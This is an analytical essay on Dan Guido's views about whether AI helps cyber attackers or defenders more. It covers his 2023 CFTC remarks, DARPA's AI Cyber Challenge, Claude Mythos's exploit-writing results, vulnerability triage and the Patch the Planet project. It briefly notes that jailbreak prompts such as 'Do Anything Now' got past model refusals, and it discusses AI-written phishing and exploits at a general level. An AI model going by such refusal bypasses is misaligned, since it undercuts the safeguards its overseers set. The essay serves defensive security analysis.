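# Dan Guido on whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

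## Dan Guido's work and his 2023 view that AI would first help attackers

Dan Guido is the co-founder and chief executive of Trail of Bits, a firm that finds security flaws in software and helps clients fix them. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly about how large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, affect both attackers and defenders of computer systems. In July 2023 he told an advisory committee of a US financial regulator that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. By 2026 he saw a larger medium-term opportunity for defenders after a dangerous year, according to podcast excerpts on CEO Interviews, a site that collects executives' remarks.

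Guido learned security from the attacker's side. As an undergraduate at what is now New York University's engineering school, he joined a student-run laboratory for offensive security, and he later taught vulnerability analysis there, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. He also worked as a consultant at iSEC Partners and set up a threat intelligence function for the Federal Reserve System. RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Dan Guido*, describes his early research on malware that criminals spread on a mass scale. He found that these campaigns relied on a very small number of vulnerabilities.

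He formed Trail of Bits in 2012 with Alexander Sotirov, and it has since grown to more than 140 engineers, according to AI Council's *Dan Guido*. In its audits, engineers read and test a client's code and report what an attacker could do to it. Leising's *Q&A With Trail of Bits Co-Founder Dan Guido* traces the firm's blockchain work to the 2016 hack of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the Ethereum network. The firm also does research for the US government, much of it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In August 2025 it won second place and $3 million in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and patch vulnerabilities. Guido therefore has first-hand evidence about AI in security work, and also a commercial interest in the subject, since his firm sells security services and uses AI to deliver them.

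In March 2023 Guido joined the Technology Advisory Committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the agency that oversees US derivatives markets, as he recalls in a post under Trail of Bits' *Publications*. The committee could advise the agency but had no formal rulemaking authority, according to FIA's *CFTC committee discusses technology and cyber issues* (2023). He became co-chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee that July. The CFTC has since replaced the committee with an Innovation Advisory Committee, and Guido is not among the 35 members listed in Markets Media's *CFTC Names Innovation Advisory Committee Members* (2026).

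### From a flaw to an installed fix

Whether AI "favors attackers" depends on the part of the work in question. Suppose, for example, that a free software library reads image files, and a bank's website uses it to open photographs of checks. The library uses the width recorded in each file without checking it. If that width is false, the library sets aside too little memory and then writes past the end of it.

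A bug is any flaw in software. This bug is also a vulnerability, because an attacker could use it to do harm. If the flaw had only made the library show some pictures upside down, it would have been a bug but not a vulnerability.

In its guide *Phases of CVD*, CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the reporting of vulnerabilities, divides what follows into discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness and deployment. If a researcher finds the false-width problem first, the library's maintainer (the person who manages the project and approves changes) gets a chance to fix it, but a criminal who finds it first has a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. AI would favor attackers during discovery if it helped them search more code than the people responsible for it, or search it sooner.

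An attacker who knows about the flaw still needs an exploit to get into the bank, in this case a picture file that overwrites exactly the right memory and makes the server run the attacker's commands. Building an exploit usually takes more skill than noticing the flaw, and on a well-protected system the attacker may need an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence. A model that supplied the missing skill would increase the number of capable attackers. Defenders write exploits too, to show that a flaw deserves attention. In the malware campaigns Guido studied, a few dependable exploits caused most of the damage, so a rise in the number of known vulnerabilities need not bring an equal rise in attacks.

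When a report arrives, the maintainer triages it by checking whether the flaw is real, whether it is new, and how serious it is. Attackers benefit if the true report is buried among false ones. The maintainer then writes a patch, a change that makes the library check the width before it sets memory aside. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, since they can compare the old code with the new. The bank stays exposed until it installs the new version. If AI shortens the time an attacker needs to build an exploit from a patch, and the bank still takes a month to install it, the attacker gains an advantage even though the maintainer made no mistakes.

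Some defenses, such as antivirus programs and intrusion detection systems, act only when an attack is under way, by looking for signs of hostile files or network traffic. Many attackers avoid software flaws altogether and send a phishing message, which tricks an employee into handing over a password. Most of what Guido said in 2023 about the near term concerned defenses against attacks already under way.

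### What AI was good at in 2023

Guido addressed the committee on July 18, 2023. He summarized his remarks in *How AI will affect cybersecurity*, and his slides are in the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). He began by rejecting two common opinions, that AI was close to magic and that it was useless. He presented it as a tool that added to human ability without replacing human judgment.

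To show where the tool helped, he charted tasks on two scales, one running from rewarding broad knowledge to requiring mastery of a narrow subject, and the other from accepting mistakes to requiring perfection. AI did best on tasks where broad knowledge counted and mistakes were acceptable. His examples were documenting a function in a program and writing a phishing email. It did badly on tasks that required mastery and correctness, such as finding and exploiting a zero-day in iOS, the iPhone's operating system.

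The result of this test depends heavily on the scale for mistakes. A phisher who sends ten thousand messages loses almost nothing if half of them are clumsy, but an exploit that is slightly wrong may crash the phone and alert its owner. The test does not distinguish between honest and criminal uses, so it cannot show by itself which side gains. That depends on which side has more tasks that tolerate mistakes.

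Guido then said his firm's experience suggested that a mid-level practitioner could work at an expert's level with the help of AI. His engineers had used it to turn machine code back into readable code, identify and trigger bugs, reason about how a program lays out its memory, write scripts to launch exploits, and spot misused cryptography. He told the committee that AI would not write the exploit but could make the person writing it more productive. These examples show that AI was useful for pieces of expert work, but it would take a controlled comparison to show that mid-level staff matched experts on whole jobs. The CFTC's *Minutes of the July 18, 2023 Meeting* (2023) give a narrower version of the claim, in which AI speeds up mid-level engineers, particularly on tasks that need breadth and tolerate mistakes.

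Trail of Bits had published discouraging results from its own test four months earlier. In a project called Toucan, its staff spent four months trying to fit Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, into their audits of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) reported that the model did well on short examples but was unreliable beyond them. On programs of under 50 lines, it passed six of seven tests of whether anyone could change a contract's owner, but small changes to those programs usually made it fail. On eight programs of more than 300 lines, it flagged 15 possible changes of ownership, four of them false. The engineers also tested it on integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it. Codex caught 10 of 11 small examples, but half of its 12 warnings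 on another five contracts were false.

The model could describe some attacks fluently without recognizing them in code. One was re-entrancy, in which a hostile contract calls back into another contract before that contract has updated its records, and so withdraws the same money twice. GPT-4, then a few days old, was better in some respects, but like Codex it failed a security exercise that Trail of Bits sometimes used in hiring. The staff warned that their evaluation did not meet scientific standards. They also suspected that some of the test material had been in Codex's training data, which would have raised its scores on the small examples.

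These failures don't necessarily contradict Guido's claim about mid-level engineers. Toucan was an attempt to get dependable answers from the model across whole contracts, whereas an engineer can discard a bad suggestion and ask again. The results support the other half of his test, that AI was weak where correctness mattered.

They are also out of date. In *Introducing EVMbench*, OpenAI reports results from a benchmark for smart contract security. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on tasks that required a complete attack draining a contract's funds, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. The vulnerabilities in that benchmark were already public. When researchers at the security firm BlockSec added incidents too recent to be in any model's training data, they found the models weaker at real-world exploitation, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026).

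### The firm's filing to the White House

On the day Guido spoke, Trail of Bits (2023) published *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, which answered a request for information on AI policy from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two of Guido's employees, Brown and Khlaaf, wrote it, although it is sometimes taken for his own opinion. They were blunter than he was about the weakness of language models, which they called poorly suited to finding vulnerabilities, especially new ones. They wrote that the models did no better than random guessing on code that was not publicly available and discussed online, and that the models' apparent skill therefore probably came from memory. They had more hope for a different kind of AI, which represents a program as a graph of connected parts.

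Michael Brown and Heidy Khlaaf nevertheless shared Guido's concern about attackers. They expected language models to reduce the expertise needed for attacks, starting with phishing. They worried more that a specialized model might quickly produce exploits for public vulnerabilities, so that attackers with little skill could strike before users installed the patches. The time before patches are installed is the bank's month of delay in the invented case, and Guido did not include it in his own list of early casualties.

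### The defenses he expected to fail first

Guido told the committee that AI would upset the balance between offense and defense, and that phishing defense would be among the first fields affected. Awareness training had long taught employees to look for bad grammar and generic greetings, but a language model could now write each target a personal, error-free message in their native language. He noted that ChatGPT already had information about him, and suggested asking it for "a perfect phishing message for Dan Guido."

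Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, had an incentive problem. A submitter could use AI to produce a well-written, plausible report at almost no cost, and only a highly paid expert could tell that it was false. These submitters may not be attackers and may only want the reward, but their false reports still take up time needed to triage real ones.

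Guido's argument about antivirus and intrusion detection applied to products that rely on signatures, which are stored patterns of known malicious code or traffic. An attacker evades a signature by rewriting the same attack in a different form. Guido compared this to translating between languages, which AI already did very well. His slide limited the point to signature-based products, but his written summary named antivirus and intrusion detection without that limit. The slide's version is safer to rely on, because the argument doesn't apply to products that watch how a program behaves. He made a similar argument about attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack. Investigators rely partly on an attacker's style, and AI could imitate someone else's.

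According to the CFTC minutes, he suggested that these defenses were at risk of becoming obsolete, but in his written summary he wrote only that they would be among the first affected. He based both versions of the forecast on reasoning about costs and incentives and offered no counts of attacks. None of the examples required a model to discover a zero-day or write a working exploit. Under his test they all count as forgiving tasks, which is why he could expect attackers to gain soon from models that his own firm had found unfit for audits.

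### Why he thought restrictions would fail

Guido argued that regulators could not solve these problems by controlling the models, for two reasons. The first was that users could get around alignment, by which he meant training a model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. He called censoring outputs "an unwinnable task that mainly frustrates amateurs and researchers." A model could not unlearn hacking techniques it had learned in training, and users had already found prompts, such as "Do Anything Now," that bypassed its refusals.

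His second reason was that capable models were already free to download. No company can withdraw a model from someone who has a copy. He considered Falcon-40B the best of these models, and it came from the United Arab Emirates, outside the reach of US regulation. He said criminals were already using open models.

This second argument holds only for tasks that open models can do. It was strong for phishing, because a modest model can write a good email. It was weaker for the hard tasks at the other end of his chart. If only the most capable closed models could help to exploit an iPhone, limiting access to them might still delay an attacker, and Guido did not show that open models had caught up. Open models also complicate a proposal by his colleagues Brown and Khlaaf, who suggested that hidden watermarks in a model's output might help investigators trace exploits and malware to the model that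 produced them. An attacker who runs an open model can leave the watermark out.

### Measurement and investment

Guido asked instead for measurement. Developers tested their models mainly on programming, he said, and nobody had an effective, systematic way to test for new abilities in cybersecurity. He wanted benchmarks that compared AI with the best existing security tools and with human experts, along with studies of people at different skill levels using language models. Those studies would have tested his own claim about mid-level practitioners. He also wanted taxonomies that tied each advance to particular risks and opportunities. He thought a new ability mattered most if it removed a hard constraint on an attacker or a defender.

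In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a team inside the British government, announced a collaboration with Trail of Bits on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI systems, with Khlaaf in charge.

Guido told the committee that AI changed costs for both sides, and he urged the development of defensive technology that used it. One of the closing points on his slides was "With investment, defense may benefit more from AI." The need for investment helps explain why he expected attackers to gain first. A phisher could start using a chatbot at once, while a defender had to pay for, test and install new tools.

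## Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities: what Guido thinks is overhyped and what is underrated

In 2023 Guido told the CFTC committee that AI would not write an exploit. At the time, his engineers could not get reliable answers from a model about contracts of a few hundred lines. By 2026 he was telling audiences that AI had made bugs cheap to find and that excitement over a new model's skill at finding them was misplaced. Part of his evidence came from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for which his firm had built a bug-finding system.

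### The AI Cyber Challenge

Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, software that finds and patches vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the code and records of the seven finalists from a field of 42. In the August 2025 final, the systems worked unattended for about 143 hours on open-source projects in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

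The rules gave the most points for work that would save developers the most time. A system earned up to two points for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It earned up to six for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. It could also earn up to one point for judging whether another tool's warning was correct, and gain or lose up to seven for grouping the evidence about each flaw. Late answers lost up to half their value, and frequent mistakes reduced a system's total.

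A crash is much easier to produce than an exploit like the picture file that would let an attacker into the bank. DARPA's previous contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, centered on exploitation, but the new one did not require exploits.

The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 of them (86%, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier) and patched 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The organizers had written most of the planted flaws themselves, so a model could not recall those from its training data, as Guido's staff suspected Codex of doing in 2023. In one respect the contest was easier than much real work, because every scored project came with harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs into the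 code, and many real projects have none.

### How Buttercup found and patched flaws

Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, relied heavily on fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) describes the steps. Buttercup would first build the image library with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. A language model would then write scripts to produce image files likely to reach untested parts of the code, and the fuzzer would repeatedly alter those files. When a file with a false width set off a sanitizer, Buttercup would save that file as a proof of vulnerability and set aside any others that caused the same crash.

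Seven AI agents, each a language model with its own part of the task, then worked out the cause of the crash, chose a fix, wrote the patch and revised it if it failed. Ordinary analysis tools gave them a searchable model of the program. Buttercup kept a patch only if the saved file no longer caused a crash and the program's other functions still worked.

Zhang and colleagues found that the team had avoided the most advanced reasoning models. Its engineers believed mid-range models would be good enough once people had divided the problem into well-defined parts. The finding supports Guido's later claim that AI could find bugs before the newest models arrived.

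Trail of Bits (2025) reported after the final that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. One of its proofs triggered a flaw the organizers had not planted. The top three teams finished as follows.

| Team | Final score | Prize | Spending in the final | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | $103,300 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | $39,600 | $181 |
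| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | $31,800 | $151 |

Trail of Bits called its cost per point remarkably efficient, but Theori's was lower. Theori lost 16.3 points to penalties for wrong answers and would otherwise have taken second place.

The scores are a poor measure of which team had the better AI. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. Buttercup was competitive early but gained little after the third of seven phases, probably because Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled files.

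### From the contest to client work

Guido and his colleague Riccardo Schirone presented lessons from the contest at a Berkeley workshop in November 2025. In their abstract, they promised to cover both finding and patching vulnerabilities, and called the balance between offense and defense "evolving" (Guido and Schirone, 2025, in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*). They did not repeat Guido's 2023 forecast that attackers would gain first, or make a new one. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who spoke at the same workshop, was more definite. In a talk posted later that month, she reported that leading models could find zero-days for "a few dollars" and saw the advantage moving to attackers (Song, 2025, in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*).

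In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, a March 2026 article for the newsletter tl;dr sec, Guido wrote that on some paid audits his firm had gone from finding about 15 bugs a week to finding 200. On these jobs, an auditor directs AI agents that search the whole codebase in parallel, then checks what they report. The firm has packaged its auditors' knowledge for the agents, including more than 20 plugins aimed at particular classes of flaw. One covers integer arithmetic, which Codex had handled unreliably in 2023.

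The increase applies only where "the codebase and scope allow it." Guido did not say how many engagements qualify, how serious the extra bugs were, or how many an attacker could use. In the same article he wrote that AI was first to find about 20% of the bugs the firm reports to clients, and that an auditor validates every one.

A rough calculation suggests how both figures could be true. If an ordinary engagement yields 15 bugs a week, all found first by people, and a high-yield one yields 200, of which AI finds 185 first, then AI's share across the company would reach 20% with only about one week of work in fifty being high-yield. The true mix could be different, especially if auditors find many of the 200 themselves or if the 20% covers a longer period. But the jump to 200 is not typical of the firm's audits.

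### His view of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About 50 organizations received access through a program called Project Glasswing, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security.

Guido thought the public reaction had fixed on the wrong ability. In a podcast excerpt published as *Dan Guido on AI*, he said that the hype was about finding bugs, which AI had been able to do "years ago." By the summer of 2025, he said, 15 or 20 AI systems could already find "an effectively unlimited number of bugs." He thought the neglected question was "what are we going to do about that?" (The site dates the podcast to April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced the model.)

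Some of the details are wrong or loose. Guido said Trail of Bits "won a whole competition," but it came second to Team Atlanta, which scored nearly 80% more points. The final took place less than a year before Anthropic's announcement, so "years ago" is an exaggeration, particularly given his own firm's results in 2023. He did not name the 15 or 20 systems. Seven systems reached the final, where they found 18 unplanted vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code over six days, a useful result but far from an unlimited supply.

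His main point is better supported than these details. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open source, so bug finding with AI was becoming available to anyone before Mythos existed.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, instead described a sudden change. It wrote that computers had been "completely incapable of doing this a few months ago," where "this" meant reasoning through source code to find the flaws that fuzzers miss (quoted in *Firefox*, LinuxBot's forum repost from the news site LWN). Buttercup relied on fuzzing, so Mozilla and Guido were partly talking about different abilities. Mozilla's wording still goes too far, because six of the seven finalists had also experimented with language models that looked for flaws more directly.

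### Firefox, curl and Pwn2Own

Guido gave three examples of easy vulnerability discovery in a talk at AI Council, also titled *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)* (2026), which CEO Interviews posted in June. He began with Mozilla's 271 security fixes in one Firefox release, 180 of which he described as highly severe.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* confirms the total of 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla found with an early version of Mythos and fixed in Firefox 150. Guido called each one a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, but one entry can cover several fixes. He also said that Mozilla had used the model out of the box. Mozilla actually ran it inside custom software that supplied tools and tests for checking each finding.

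The Firefox case supports Guido's claim that finding vulnerabilities is now cheap, but it counts against his claim that nobody needed a new model. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to only 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The comparison was not controlled, because Mozilla's engineers had been refining their methods since February. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also gives some credit to other models. Even so, it is hard to attribute twelve times as many fixes to better methods alone.

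The gain was in volume and speed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the browser's defects "finite" and thought defenders could find them all, whereas Guido expects the supply of bugs to be unlimited.

Guido's second example was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He said that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had used a combination of tools to find and fix 200 to 300 flaws over eight to ten months. That count covers flaws in general, not just vulnerabilities. Guido said that when Mythos examined the same code, it reported five problems, and only one low-severity bug survived review.

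In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) confirms that Mythos found only one vulnerability. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Mythos Identifies Low-Severity Vulnerability in cURL*, three of the other four reports were false positives and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Guido had described all four as effectively false positives or duplicates. Guido also said that Stenberg ran the model, but Stenberg never got access and accepted an offer to have someone else run it. In a passage quoted on bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing." He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

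This is the best evidence for Guido's view of Mythos, although it comes from one program that other AI tools had already searched for months. Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October 2026 release would fix 22, one of them significant, so the short list didn't mean that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities. Either the Mythos scan missed many flaws or new code introduced more. Curl has since enrolled in a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for important open-source software, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

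The third example was Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on popular products. Guido said the organizers had to shut it down that week after receiving more than 100 submissions, all full exploit chains. This claim is weaker than the other two because his remarks are the only source for it. He may have meant only that the organizers stopped accepting entries, in which case they would not have tested the entries they turned away. He also did not say how many entrants had used AI. If he was right about the quality of the submissions, Pwn2Own is the only one of his three examples that concerns exploits as well as bugs.

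### Writing exploits

The best reply to Guido is that Anthropic's Mythos model advanced most in writing exploits. Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), an essay by the founder of a company that sells code-scanning tools, makes this argument. According to Schneier on Security, Mythos turned a set of vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, whereas Anthropic's previous leading model managed two. These are counts of attacks, and more than one attack can use the same vulnerability.

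The AI Cyber Challenge produced nothing comparable, because its systems only had to cause a crash. Guido can point to 2025 as evidence that AI was already finding bugs, but not that it was already writing exploits on this scale. In 2023 he listed exploiting an iPhone zero-day among the tasks AI was least suited to. The Firefox result is a large step toward that, although it does not show that Mythos could take over an iPhone.

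Experts disagreed about whether public models could do the same. Schneier on Security reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Semgrep replied that a vulnerability is much easier to recognize after someone has pointed to the code that contains it, and one of its researchers found that few models could locate the published flaws without strong hints. Aisle's result also concerned finding vulnerabilities, which Guido already considered cheap, so it is weak evidence that public models could match Mythos at exploiting them. But Mythos did not keep its lead for long. The UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level on its cyber evaluations.

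Schneier and Lie also had a doubt that applies to both sides of the argument. Anthropic said its security contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but it did not publish how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. Without that rate, outsiders could not tell how much skilled human work went into the successes.

Guido does not deny that AI helps people write exploits. In another excerpt from the same podcast, *Dan Guido on cybersecurity*, he gave people's ability to write exploits for the growing stock of known flaws as a reason to expect more attacks. His firm later reported that a newer model had chained zero-days into a working exploit. His complaint about the hype is therefore fair when applied to finding bugs, but it leaves out exploit writing, the ability that most distinguished Mythos from the systems of 2025. This also makes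 his neglected question more urgent, because a company has less time to deal with a flaw if a model can quickly turn it into an attack.

Writing exploits also helps defenders. Models still report flaws that do not exist, and Semgrep points out that a working exploit proves a flaw is real, so a defender can discard the reports for which the model cannot produce one. But an exploit that works in the model's tests may fail against a client who runs the same software behind other protections. In the AI Council talk, Guido said that models remained "really bad" at judging whether a flaw was exploitable in a client's environment.

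## Judging and patching vulnerabilities: where Guido says the bottleneck now lies

Guido's main argument in 2026 starts from the claim that bugs are easy to find. If that is true, the number of bugs found is a poor measure of who is safer. Safety depends more on how quickly people can work out which bugs are dangerous, fix them and get the fixes to users.

In his AI Council talk, *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)*, Guido borrowed a comparison from the vulnerability researcher Halvar Flake (Thomas Dullien), who calls the situation a liquidity crunch, not a solvency problem. A solvent borrower owns more than it owes, but it can still fail if every lender asks for repayment on the same day. Here the debt is the stock of old flaws already in the code, the cash is the time of people able to fix them, and AI has made all the debt fall due at once.

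The comparison is fairly hopeful, because a crunch ends when the borrower has paid. But it fits poorly with Guido's view, in *Dan Guido on AI*, that the supply of bugs is effectively unlimited, because then the debt could never be cleared. Flake's comparison works better if each program has a limited number of serious flaws and its developers fix them faster than they add new ones.

Guido also cited Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, who expects the real disaster to be the wave of patches that follows the wave of discoveries. Every patch creates work for everyone who runs the software. The bank with the image library has to test and install the new version, and do the same for hundreds of other programs it depends on. Guido said most companies could not keep up with the fixes, "let alone the volume of findings."

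### Triage of findings a lab had already reviewed

His best evidence comes from his own firm's work. An AI company that he did not name sends Trail of Bits hundreds of findings a week from one of its cyber models, the restricted models built for security work. It sends only those that its own process has rated high or critical, and its staff have already reviewed them. Guido said that fewer than half survive his engineers' triage. If his categories do not overlap, a batch of 200 would divide like this:

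| Result of triage | Share | Findings out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could reproduce it | 10% | 20 |
| False positive | 10% | 20 |
| The project had already patched it | 20% | 40 |
| Real, but medium instead of critical | 15% | 30 |
| Survived | 45% | 90 |

The model did better than "fewer than half" suggests. The 30 downgraded findings are still flaws that need fixing, so 120 of the 200 findings need a patch. Another 40 were real flaws that projects had already patched. On this reading, the model reported a nonexistent flaw in at most 40 cases, and the largest single category of waste came from not checking the current version of the code.

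Software can easily catch that kind of failure, and Trail of Bits has built a checker to do it. It fetches the latest code, reruns the demonstration that came with the finding, looks for an existing patch and removes duplicates. Guido put the cost at about $5 a bug, which is $1,000 for the batch, or roughly $11 for each of the 90 survivors. He did not say how many bad findings the checker catches, but from his description it should remove most of the 20 that nobody can reproduce and the 40 with existing patches, leaving about 140 for an engineer to look at.

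### Exploitability as a human task

Guido said this first pass was "not the hard part." His engineers spend their time working out whether an attacker could use the flaw against a particular client. They have to know how the client has deployed the software, what the client is trying to protect, and whether the flaw combines with others into a real route of attack. Then they have to give the flaw a severity rating that the client's head of security would act on.

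How urgent the image library's flaw is depends on how a bank uses the library. Suppose the bank converts every uploaded check to a standard format on an isolated machine before the library opens it. The false width never reaches the vulnerable code, and the flaw can wait for the next routine update. A second bank that passes customers' pictures straight to the library would need to fix it immediately. Both banks run the same code, so a model that reads only the code would give both the same rating.

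According to Guido, that rating is usually too high. He said even the latest models, including Anthropic's Opus 4, still inflated severity when his staff asked them to review findings. Because the human part of the work does not scale with the number of bugs, he expects it to become more valuable as bugs get easier to find.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* partly supports him. The company's engineers found that without guidance, models rate everything as critical. But results improved when a project wrote down its security assumptions and severity criteria, and the model was given a file with instructions to consult them. The documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains cryptography software for Python, was "dramatically effective" at cutting false positives. So some of the model's apparent poor judgment comes from missing information. A client could similarly describe its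 deployment to a model, although few companies have an accurate description.

### Patch the Planet

Trail of Bits and OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June 2026 to judge and patch vulnerabilities in open-source projects for free. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) had described maintainers' inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked detail or identified no real error. This was close to what Guido predicted in 2023 for bug bounties, except that autonomous agents now sent many of the reports.

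OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes who does what. OpenAI supplies its most capable security models. Trail of Bits' engineers agree on priorities with each project's maintainers, search the code, reproduce each finding, correct its severity rating, and write and test patches. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, and the security firm Calif help with triage, disclosure and further searching. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to announce them. Software agents filter the findings first, but an engineer reviews every security issue before a maintainer sees it, because the models still produce many false positives.

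The first week covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and maintainers had merged 37 patches by the time the firm published its results. It also filed 51 public issues, and the projects had closed 19 of them with a fix. These numbers exclude private reports. They also include a good deal of work unrelated to vulnerabilities, such as new tests, a clearer confirmation message and extra features, so 37 is not a count of vulnerabilities fixed.

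Guido described the effort in WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. The opening sprint took 25 engineers, about a fifth of the company, five days. "Only about half the time was spent finding bugs," he said, and the rest went to customizing agents for each project and teaching maintainers to use them. He meant this as evidence that the project did more than hunt for bugs, but it also suggests that finding them still takes a lot of expert time. The engineers had unlimited use of the best available models and still spent about half of the 125 person-days on discovery, though that half may include time spent confirming what they found.

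By early November the project had grown to 72 codebases, and Trail of Bits' public tally listed 2,055 issues reported, 679 patches written and 472 merged. Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the patches, but the firm had written only one patch for every three reports. Even with OpenAI's funding, the project showed the pattern we would expect from Guido's argument.

The backlog is smaller than the tally makes it look. The page lists 1,376 issues as confirmed and awaiting a patch, but that figure is the total minus the patches written. A slightly earlier copy of Trail of Bits' full list labels the total "potential bugs reported" and notes that it includes reports closed during triage, so some of the 1,376 will never need a patch. The issues also vary greatly in importance. More than a hundred concern Scapy, a tool for building and inspecting network traffic, and many of those involve a malformed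 packet that stops the program from recording.

Maintainers' comments on the project's website are favorable, but the firm chose which ones to publish. One maintainer still gave useful evidence on exploitability, writing that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project." Another praised the findings and added that it would take a while to get through them all.

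### Guido's commercial interest, and what others can check

Guido gains if people accept this argument. His firm sells the expert judgment he says is becoming scarce, and in the AI Council talk he said exploitability was where Trail of Bits would provide "a ton of value." OpenAI funds the firm's work on Patch the Planet and gives the firm unmetered use of its models. Guido also said that the leading AI companies were in effect "picking winners" by giving a few firms access to their cyber models, and that he was lucky to be among them. The day after Patch the Planet launched, he discussed it in an interview that Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026) labels as paid for.

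This is a reason to separate the claims that outsiders can check from those they cannot, though it doesn't make him wrong. Anyone can open the public list of issues, follow the links to the proposed patches and see whether a maintainer merged them. Outsiders cannot check the triage percentages, which are round numbers from a talk. They describe findings from an unnamed company, and Guido released no data behind them. He also released no data for the $5 check or for his statement that models inflate severity, although the maintainer's comment and the field notes from Guido's engineers support the statement about severity. He was openly guessing when he estimated that AI companies are probably holding 10,000 unreported bugs each.

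### How good are patches written by AI?

If models could write reliable patches by themselves, much of the bottleneck would disappear. Researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested whether they can in a study called FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects." 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the method. The team took six vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Linux and Chrome, and asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix each one 540 times per model. They varied the tools available to the model and the accuracy of the information in the prompt. They threw out 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked for the official patch.

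The team deliberately chose vulnerabilities that would make the test hard. In Bressers's interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026), Hoodlet, a co-author of the study, explained that they wanted severe flaws less than two months old, so that a model could not have learned the answer in training. Each fix also had to involve changes in several places.

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Only 26% of the patches removed the vulnerability and left everything else working. Another 20.1% removed it but changed the program's behavior in an unwanted way, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, nearly all of that last group (49.3% of all patches) left at least one route of attack open, and very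 few added a new flaw.

More than a third of the patches that closed the hole were fragile. They blocked the path to the dangerous code but left the code in place. A fragile patch for the image library might reject pictures with one particular false width, and an attacker would only need to choose another false width. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet said that about 17% of patches remained after the team filtered out fragile ones. The article quotes him as giving that figure as a share of the clean fixes alone, but it matches the study's other numbers only as a share of all patches.

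The models produced clean patches 31% of the time when given carefully checked guidance on the cause and the fix, and 15% of the time when given wrong guidance. A mistaken diagnosis during triage therefore roughly halves the chance of a good patch later, but even with correct triage, most of these attempts would not have produced a clean patch.

An attempt cost between $2 and $3, including automated validation. At a success rate of 26%, that comes to only about $10 for each clean patch. As with bugs, judging patches now costs more than producing them, and 1Password's figures don't include the cost of finding out which one in four attempts is clean.

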